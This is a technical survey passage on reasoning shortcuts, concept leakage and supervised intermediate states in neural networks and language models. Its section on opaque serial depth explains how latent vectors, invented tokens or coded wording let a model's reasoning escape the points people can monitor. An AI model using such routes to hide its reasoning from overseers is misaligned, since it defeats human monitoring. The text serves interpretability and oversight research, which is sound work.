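Research on *neuro-symbolic* models shows how far states can differ from their intended meanings when training supervises only the answers. In the usual design, a network turns an input such as an image into symbols, and a fixed, hand-written rule computes the answer from them. The rule's only input is the symbols, so there is no bypass, and the last step is correct by construction.

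*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but gives the symbols unintended meanings. Its example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light always makes the right decision. If the same network is used in an ambulance with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

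A smaller example comes from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A network reads images of handwritten digits one at a time, and a fixed rule adds two of them. The training data contain only two problems:

```
image of 4 + image of 5 = 9
image of 3 + image of 2 = 5
```

A network trained only on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could read each digit correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 ways of reading the four images fit the data, of which one is correct and 59 are shortcuts.

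### How to count the shortcuts

The 2023 paper gives a general formula. Let g be a combination of true symbols, such as (4, 5), and let α be a map that sends each g to the combination the network reports. The number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α with rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in training) − 1

where the 1 stands for the correct map. The formula assumes that each input has one correct set of symbols and that those symbols determine the answer. It counts only networks that always read the same symbols in the same way. If at least one shortcut exists, a network can also divide its probability between different readings.

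If a rule outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same, two combinations of bits lead to each answer. For each of the four inputs, the network can report either combination that gives the right answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible maps from the true bits to the reported bits. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network must read each bit separately with the same weights, only the correct map and the one that swaps 0 and 1 throughout remain.

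The number of maps grows very quickly when many combinations share an answer, because M such combinations multiply it by M^M. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so for a network that reads both images together, that sum alone contributes a factor of ten billion.

Addition leaves no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately and training includes every pair. Each digit is then also paired with itself, and the total identifies it. For example, two identical digits that add up to 14 must both be 7. Identical pairs don't identify the bits under XOR, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both give 0.

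Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, measured this difference in trained models. They gave a model with no bypass the correct rule and scored its answers and its digits with F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect model. When the task was to add two digits, the model scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the digits. When the task was only to determine whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.43 on the digits.

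For larger problems, the *rsbench* software from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) can estimate the number of shortcuts before any training. It turns the conditions on α into a logical formula and approximately counts the formula's solutions.

### Supervision that removes shortcuts

We can apply the same count to several kinds of extra training in the two-problem example:

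| Added to the two sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The network must be able to redraw each image from its digit | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger than the second | 15 |
| The correct label for images of 5 | 6 |
| The product of the two digits | 4 |
| The correct labels for images of 5 and 3 | 1 |
| Two more problems, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Redrawing the images rules out readings that give two different images the same digit, but the network can still swap digits. The product is more informative, but in this example sums and products together still leave four readings, although Marconato and colleagues write that they leave only the correct one. Four remain because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product.

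Labels are the most direct remedy for swapped meanings, and the step loss supplies them for supervised states. A network that gets every state right on the inputs the loss covers cannot have swapped their meanings there. But a flexible network may fit the labels for every combination in training and misread the others, so in the worst case every combination needs labels. Reading each input separately greatly reduces that number. In the modulo-23 example, a network that reads both numbers together might need labels for all 529 pairs, while one that reads each number separately with the same weights needs labels for only 23 values.

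A few labelled examples may be enough if the inputs fall into clear groups. The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each input with the average position of a few labelled examples of each concept. Without those labels, all images of a digit could be grouped together and still receive the wrong name. Marconato and colleagues explain that, with at least one labelled example per concept, the method leaves no more shortcuts than full labelling if the groups are separate. That condition may fail for complicated images. In their survey of published results, concept labels prevented shortcuts in the arithmetic and logic tests, but not in the driving test.

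The labels also have to be right. Debole and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models whose labels came from vision-language models instead of human experts. Depending on the task, these labels could differ considerably from expert labels, and the bottleneck models often predicted the answer correctly from poor concepts.

When no labels are available, researchers can train several networks and compare their symbols. If networks with equally good answers disagree about the symbols, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that none has, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

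### When the network also learns the next step

In most networks with supervised states, the step after the state is also learned, so errors can occur there too. A network can misread the digits and learn a rule that compensates for the mistake. In a small version of the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the network also learns it.

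They then tested what different labels achieve in a concept bottleneck model. The models trained on pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd then even, and were tested on pairs that were even then odd. Some models received digit labels, some received examples where the final layer had to give the answer from the correct digits, and some received both.

| Digit labels | Examples of the rule | Answers, familiar kinds of pair | Answers, even then odd |
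|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without any labels, a network can reduce each digit to 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtract the second value from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, and two odd or two even digits give 0. An even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which never occurs in training.

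The third row is the most relevant to supervised states. Training on digit labels gave the model's states their intended meanings, but its final layer was never trained on an even digit followed by an odd one, and it got most of those pairs wrong. They are unseen transitions, like the 29 missing pairs of numbers.

Even the last row does not show that the model learned the rule properly. When Bortolotti and colleagues fed the correct digits directly into the final layer, it scored only 0.69 on the unfamiliar pairs, with large differences between runs, although the complete model scored 0.97. The states were soft, so the final layer may have relied on details of the model's digit probabilities that the correct digits lack.

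### Different circuits with the same results

If the adding step gives the right answer for all 529 pairs, it could do so in several ways. It might store 529 separate answers, or add the numbers and subtract 23 whenever the total is too large, or treat each number as an angle on a clock with 23 hours and add the angles.

With hard states, all these circuits give the same output for every input. Replacing the states and checking the answer therefore cannot distinguish them, and a bottleneck at the states does not rule any of them out.

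For a simple addition, it hardly matters whether a circuit adds the numbers or looks up a stored answer, since the result is correct either way. The difference matters when some pairs are missing from training, because a circuit that adds would still get those pairs right, while one that looks up answers would have none stored for them. It also matters when a single step covers something larger, such as choosing a plan. Two networks might choose the same plan in every test for different reasons, and a person may want to monitor those reasons.

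### Opaque serial depth

When more computation fits between two supervised states, more reasoning can occur that isn't represented in those states. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure this computation in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They describe a model as a circuit of simple operations, each on one or two numbers, and mark the points that a person can interpret. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path between such points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

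Operations that can run in parallel add no depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three levels: four additions, then two, then one. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with text tokens as the interpretable points, these limits range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

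Latent steps that nobody can interpret increase this depth, but writing more text does not, because each token ends one opaque path and starts another. A model like the smallest Gemma with 100 such latent steps would have a depth limit of about 449,000. An interpretable state after every tenth step would reduce that limit to about 44,900, and one after every step would reduce it to 4,490.

The reduction in opaque depth requires a real bottleneck. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can write text while also passing latent vectors from step to step. Its opaque depth stays high because the long path through the vectors remains. Similarly, adding supervised states beside a bypass leaves the opaque depth unchanged, however closely spaced the states are.

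Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research also set a strict standard for which points count as interpretable. The model must have learned their meanings from text or other material that people understand. Designers may not add new kinds of output, such as latent vectors or invented tokens, or train the model to use words as a code for something else. Gradients from later steps may not pass back through these points, since this could reshape the points in ways people can't understand.

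The latent vectors of Coconut and SIM-CoT do not meet this standard, even if a decoder can recover the intended step from them, and neither do learned codebooks trained with straight-through gradients. The standard is meant for language models and does not fit small networks trained from scratch, but the concern about gradients applies to them too. Teacher forcing avoids the problem because no gradient passes from one step to the previous one.

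### How closely to space the states

Closer spacing also makes the steps easier to test. If a network adds four numbers modulo 23 in a single step, there are 23⁴ = 279,841 combinations to check. With a hard state after each addition, there are three steps with 529 combinations each. But closer spacing requires more labels and, as in ForgetNet, adds more cuts for the training signal to cross.

Low depth limits only computation that has to happen in sequence, so it does not guarantee that the network follows the intended steps. For example, if each operation can be any function of two numbers, as in Sheffield and colleagues' definition, the counting method mentioned earlier can sort 16 numbers with one level for the comparisons and four for the counting. Insertion sort needs at least 15 comparisons in sequence.

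Their approximate formula gives a depth of about 78 for a single transformer layer with 4,096-entry vectors and an 8,192-token text. Even with a supervised state after every layer, the network would therefore have enough depth to find the whole sorted order in one step. To prevent that, a designer has to restrict what each step can read. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did this by letting each position exchange numbers only with its neighbours.

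Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that an interpretable point is only a snapshot of part of the computation. Written reasoning often explains more, because language models learn from text in which people explain their steps. A state that holds the number 7 includes no such explanation. States are close enough together when a designer can completely test each step between them, or when it no longer matters how the network carries out the step.

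### Three claims about supervised states

A statement that a network "reasons through its supervised states" can combine three claims: the answer depends on the state, the state means what its label says, and the step that follows is the intended one. Any of these can fail while the training answers are correct. In the running example, the intended computation is s = a + b and then s × c, both modulo 10:

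| Network | Answer depends on the state | State means what its label says | Next step is the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the answer directly from a, b and c | No | Yes | No |
| Holds s + 5 instead of s, trained without step labels and only on even c | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computes s × 2^(c−1), trained only on c = 1 and c = 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The error made by the network in the second row does not affect its output when c is even, because adding 5 to s adds 5c to the product, and 5c is then a multiple of 10.

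Showing that a network *depends* on its supervised states requires evidence about the paths information takes. Closing every bypass forces the information through the states as a group, but the network may still not use some of them, as GeoLatent made little use of its direction states. Checking whether the network depends on a particular state requires a replacement test.

Checking what a state *means* requires correct labels, preferably for inputs unlike those in training. Replacing states is not enough, because if an experimenter overwrites the state with 5 when c is 2, the network in the second row outputs 0, as the intended network would. Only a comparison with the true sum shows that its states are wrong. Labels cannot rule out leakage in soft states, but an experimenter can check for it by swapping in a state with the same label from a different input. If the answer changes, the state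 carries information beyond its label.

Checking the *procedure* requires testing the step itself. If the states are hard and there are few combinations, a designer can try them all. If there are too many, the next best evidence comes from testing kinds of combination that training left out, such as the even-then-odd pairs. Both tests show only whether the step gives the right result. To find out how it produces that result, researchers have to examine the circuit inside the step, as Altabaa and colleagues did for addition.

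## Accuracy lost when supervised states omit what the task needs

A network can depend on its supervised states, give them their intended meanings, and perform the intended next step, yet still answer wrongly because the states may omit information the answer requires. This problem differs from ForgetNet's training difficulties and the limits of hard attention because neither better optimization nor a more flexible next step can recover information that never gets through the bottleneck.

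### The best accuracy with one fact missing

A set of steps is *complete* for a task if, once we know their correct values, the input tells us nothing more about the answer. In symbols,

I(Y; X | C) = 0

where X is the input, Y the correct answer, and C the correct values of all the supervised steps together.

In the running example, the last layers have everything they need if both s and c reach them. Suppose a designer supervises only s and closes every other path, including the one for c. The network then has to guess the answer from s:

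| Value of s | Possible answers, all equally likely | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | All ten digits | 10% |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | The five even digits | 20% |
| 5 | 0 and 5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Every value of s is equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is 27%. No guess beats 0 in any row, so a network that always answers 0 also reaches 27%, and knowing s doesn't improve accuracy. The missing information, I(Y; X | C), averages 2.36 bits.

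The answer loss can't fall below 2.36 bits unless information about c gets through. A soft state can encode c in its decimals, for instance by holding 7.02 when s = 7 and c = 2. So when the supervised steps are incomplete, a strict bottleneck has to lose accuracy, while leaking the missing information through a loose one lowers the training loss.

Completeness is easy to achieve for a textbook algorithm, because its hints can record everything the next step needs, but it is much harder for images. In the standard version of the bird dataset, 112 concepts are enough to identify the species, because the dataset's designers gave each species its own combination of concepts. A model with only 22 of those concepts cannot distinguish species that differ only in the other 90.

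### Hybrid models and concept embeddings

When concepts are incomplete, designers often preserve accuracy by adding a *side channel*, an unsupervised path beside the supervised states. A *hybrid* concept bottleneck model does this with extra bottleneck entries that have no target. In the running example, one extra entry could carry c, the only other value the network needs. But nothing restricts the extra entries to c. If there are three, they could carry a, b and c, and the network could compute the answer from them without using s.

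The concept embedding model puts the side channel inside the states. For each concept, it computes one vector for "yes" and one for "no" from the input x, and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability p:

state = p × v_yes(x) + (1 − p) × v_no(x)

When a person corrects the concept, they set p to 1 or 0, which makes the state equal to one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the input and can carry other information about it, so the leaked information remains after the correction. With 22 concepts and 16 entries per vector, the bottleneck holds 352 numbers instead of 22.

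### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage rests on two premises. The first is that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Methods that find concepts automatically still produce less accurate models than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concepts also miss something. The second is that people do not want to give up accuracy for interpretability, as several user studies found. If both are true, a useful model needs a way to use information that correct concept labels cannot carry.

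Whether the second premise holds depends on who uses the model. Someone who wants to identify a bird will probably prefer the more accurate classifier, but a developer who monitors a model for unwanted reasoning may accept some loss of accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if each state can be split into a part that represents the concept and a residual part R, and two conditions hold. *Sufficiency* requires the residual parts to supply the missing information:

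I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

In the running example, R satisfies this if it holds c. *Localization* requires the information about a concept to be in the part of the bottleneck that a correction overwrites. Formally, this part should be as informative about the answer, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept is given the other concepts.

Taken literally, this formula rules out even the ideal split, where the concept part holds s and the residual holds c. s provides 2.36 bits of information about the product when c is known, but only 0.68 bits on its own. The formula suits tasks where the concepts and the missing facts contribute separately to the answer, rather than tasks where the next step combines them.

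To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the answer that the model gives after all its concepts have been corrected:

L_int = average of −log P(y | correct concepts, R)

L = L_answer + λ L_step + λ_int L_int

If the final layers make the best use of what they receive, L_int equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training cannot change the first term, so lowering the loss means putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. The proof assumes localization, which the loss does not directly enforce. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to emerge anyway, because using the supplied concepts should be simpler than recomputing them and storing them elsewhere.

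One experiment supports this expectation. In an ordinary network with no concept loss, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons and overwrote them with the correct concepts when computing L_int. Afterwards, each neuron's own value predicted its concept with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance.

### Results with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment used the bird photographs with the 22 concepts in a random quarter of the concept groups. A hybrid model with 500 unsupervised entries, trained with L_int, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly. A model with little leakage, whose final layer had learned only from true concept labels, identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

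With L_int, the hybrid model also became more accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the low-leakage model with all 22 concepts correct. Without L_int, supplying correct concepts did not improve the accuracy of large hybrid models or of several other leaky designs.

To see whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the final layer for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared 2.0 with the low-leakage model. Comparing only the largest weights does not measure how much the 500 other entries contribute, because many small weights can add up, and an unsupervised entry with a large value can matter even if its weight is small.

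### Objections to the defence

Almudévar and colleagues object that correcting a leaky state can change more than the concept. An ordinary concept bottleneck has no defined value for a corrected concept, so in practice researchers set the state to the 5th percentile of its normal values for "no" and the 95th for "yes". If the state also carried a fact missing from the supervised concepts, replacing its value erases that fact, just as overwriting 7.02 with 5 erases c = 2.

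In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, which used animal photographs and only 9 of 85 concepts, models with one number per concept beat the low-leakage model when trained with L_int, but their accuracy fell as they received correct concepts. Hybrid models and concept embeddings avoid this drop because a correction leaves their extra information in place.

Critics also argue that people can't follow a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts can't fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either. But this reply doesn't distinguish the model's prediction from the correct answer. If only hard concepts reach the final layers, they completely determine the prediction, even when they are not enough to identify the correct species. A person can then see exactly which concepts led to a mistake. If the final layers also receive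 500 unsupervised entries, the same displayed concepts can lead to different predictions, and the display doesn't show why.

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken the effect of corrections when new inputs differ from the training data, and that a side channel may pick up accidental patterns. A side channel gives such shortcuts a route to the answer that bypasses the concepts, though the paper sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. In a test with 717 types of scene and about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unsupervised entries during training to stop them from memorising the images.

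### Whether L_int makes the answer depend on the steps

The defence is fairly convincing for a bird classifier that experts want to correct, since the hybrid model was much more accurate and used the corrections. It is less convincing when supervised states are meant to rule out other computations. Suppose the parallel network has s in its supervised state and a, b and c in a side channel. Replacing s with its correct value changes nothing, so L_int is zero even though the network doesn't use s.

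When a network is trained with L_int, its reward for using the supplied concepts comes mainly from inputs where it would otherwise get those concepts wrong. Such errors may be common with photographs, but a network that always adds a and b correctly gets no such reward.

A stronger objective would also supply wrong values and train the network to follow them. If the experimenter overwrites 7 with 5 and c is 2, the target becomes 0 instead of 4, and the parallel network now has a nonzero loss. This objective requires knowing the correct next step for every combination of values, which is possible in arithmetic but not in bird classification, where many combinations of concepts belong to no species.

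If the designer knows which fact is missing, closing the side channel and adding that fact as another supervised state would give a firmer guarantee. In the chained network, for example, the arrow from c to the answer restores full accuracy and still leaves s as the only source of information about a and b.

### Concept layers in language models

The next word in a text can depend on almost anything that came before it, so a short list of concepts is never complete for a language model. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a text classifier without a side channel and a text generator with one.

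The classifiers used between 208 and 476 concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. Their accuracy came within 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuned models on four datasets and was slightly higher on two. This suggests that the concepts were nearly complete, although the concept labels depended partly on the correct answers. Sun and colleagues automatically scored each text for every concept, then set a concept's score to zero if it belonged to a different class from the text. For example, "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a positive review that complained about prices would get a zero for it. Before this correction, accuracy was 1 to 5 points below that of the ordinary models.

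For generation, they added a concept layer and an unsupervised layer side by side after the last layer of Llama 3 8B. A final linear layer takes both as input and predicts the next token. To stop the model from relying only on the unsupervised layer, they used *adversarial training*. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from that layer's output, while the layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uniform.

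The test was whether the generated text matched a concept when that concept was set to 100 and the others to zero. The table also gives the text's perplexity under the original Llama model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Dataset and number of concepts | Steering success without adversarial training | With it | Perplexity: ordinary model | Concept model without adversarial training | With it |
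|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2) | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp (2) | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| AG News (4) | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia (14) | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

Adversarial training raised steering success by 25 to 55 points but barely changed the accuracy of the concept layer. So a model can recognise a concept equally well whether or not the concept has much influence on what it writes. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity too small to matter, because broken text can have a perplexity of about 500. But perplexity doubled on Yelp, and most of that increase came with the concept layer. The steering test used an extreme value, so it does not show how much the concepts influence ordinary text.

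### Steerling-8B and its residual

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, uses far more concepts (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). It is a diffusion language model, which fills in several hidden tokens at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, and an automatic system labelled passages of the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. The model also learned three times as many unnamed concepts without labels.

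After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits the hidden vector h into three parts:

```
h_out    = named + unnamed + residual
residual = h - named - unnamed
```

The named and unnamed parts are each a sum of learned concept vectors, weighted by how strongly the model detects each concept. Only h_out goes to the linear output layer, so the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from the named part, the unnamed part and the residual. But substituting the second line into the first gives h_out = h. With the whole residual in place, the module passes on everything an ordinary model would, so it divides up the vector but isn't a bottleneck.

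Training randomly drops parts of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. At least half the time, training also replaces the predicted values of the named concepts with their labels, partly to limit leakage. A loss term also penalises covariance between the named concepts and the residual.

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through concepts by adding the sizes of the named and unnamed concepts' contributions, then dividing by the total size of those contributions and the residual's. Steerling-8B scored 87.6%. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the named share could be much smaller. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts contribute +5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +1, the measure gives 91%, even though the concepts' contributions cancel out and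 the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, which would force all information through the concepts, but this reduced capability so much in their comparison that they kept the residual. The named concepts and the much larger unnamed set together were therefore not enough to replace the full hidden vector, at least with that training method.

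With the residual, Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differed in training data and design, so this comparison does not isolate the concepts' effect on accuracy. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the module. The module slightly changed how quickly the loss fell as computing power increased, but they found no penalty that grew with scale. The module's share of the parameters also shrinks, from 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B. Because this design can pass on the whole hidden vector, a small drop in performance is unsurprising and does not suggest that a strict version would perform as well.

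The module's position is another limitation, because later tokens attend to cached vectors from the layers below it, and those vectors never pass through the concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead exposes concept dimensions at several transformer layers. The model learns these dimensions itself, so they may not match the steps a designer has in mind.

### A bypass that linear tests miss

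Sun and colleagues' classifier and Steerling-8B's covariance penalty both detect only linear relationships between the side channel and the concepts. This may suit their models, because only a linear layer follows the concepts and side channel, but it would not be enough for a supervised reasoning step followed by more computation.

Suppose a side channel holds a and b, with a separate unit for each possible digit. Neither a nor b alone gives any information about s, because the other digit could be anything. The covariance between these units and the units for s is therefore zero, and a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy can do no better than assign each value of s a probability of 10%. Neither test would detect that the side channel determines s, but later nonlinear layers could add a and b without using the supervised state.

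### How compressing steps affects accuracy

In latent reasoning, the model can usually still see the question, so the steps do not have to carry everything the answer needs. But each latent step must hold the content of a written step in a few vectors, and the model can lose some of that content. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 on grade-school math problems. They replaced the steps of each written solution with latent vectors one at a time, starting with the first, while training the model to predict the remaining text.

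They also compared two extra losses. One pulls each latent vector towards the average of the token vectors in the corresponding written step. The other uses a decoder, as in SIM-CoT.

| Training | Vectors per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | – | 18.7% |
| Steps replaced one by one | 1 | 31.2% |
| The same, with averages as targets | 1 | 23.2% |
| The same, with a decoder | 1 | 34.9% |
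| The same, with a decoder | 2 | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | – | 43.1% |

The best of these latent models scored 4 points below written reasoning. When only the first step was latent, one and two vectors per step gave the same accuracy, about 35%. Two stages later, accuracy was 30.7% with one vector and 35.6% with two, so the tighter compression did more harm once it applied to more of the solution. The second vector also gives the model another round of computation, so extra capacity may not explain the whole gain. With one latent vector for every token of the solution, accuracy approached but did not exceed that of written reasoning.

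Chen and colleagues tested how much information the averages lose by giving a model the correct average for every step and training it to predict the answer. It reached 41.2% accuracy, close to that of written reasoning, but it had an advantage because the last step usually contains the answer. In one example, the last step is 600 − 240 = 360 and the answer is 360. A model that could read the correct steps in full should get nearly every problem right. An average mixes the tokens together and does not preserve which number came after the equals sign.

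Generating the averages was a separate problem, and the model that had to do so scored 18 points lower than the model that was given them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how much of the written steps the latent vectors preserve. They froze each model's vectors and trained another network to reconstruct the steps from them. Reconstruction was best for the decoder-trained model, which was also the most accurate of the six latent models they compared. But the model with averages as targets, from which steps were hardest to recover, was still more accurate (23.2%) than the three models trained without the gradual replacement.

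One of those three had a decoder for each latent step and otherwise learned only from the answer. It scored 18.2%, no better than a model without reasoning. Its training signal still concentrated on the first latent vector. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model stored the information the decoder needed but largely bypassed the later vectors when it answered.

The accuracy gap between latent and written reasoning also depends on the task. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the model trained by replacing steps one by one reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for written reasoning and 78.6% for answers alone. As with Coconut on ProsQA, the gain over answers alone may come from training on written solutions rather than from the latent steps.
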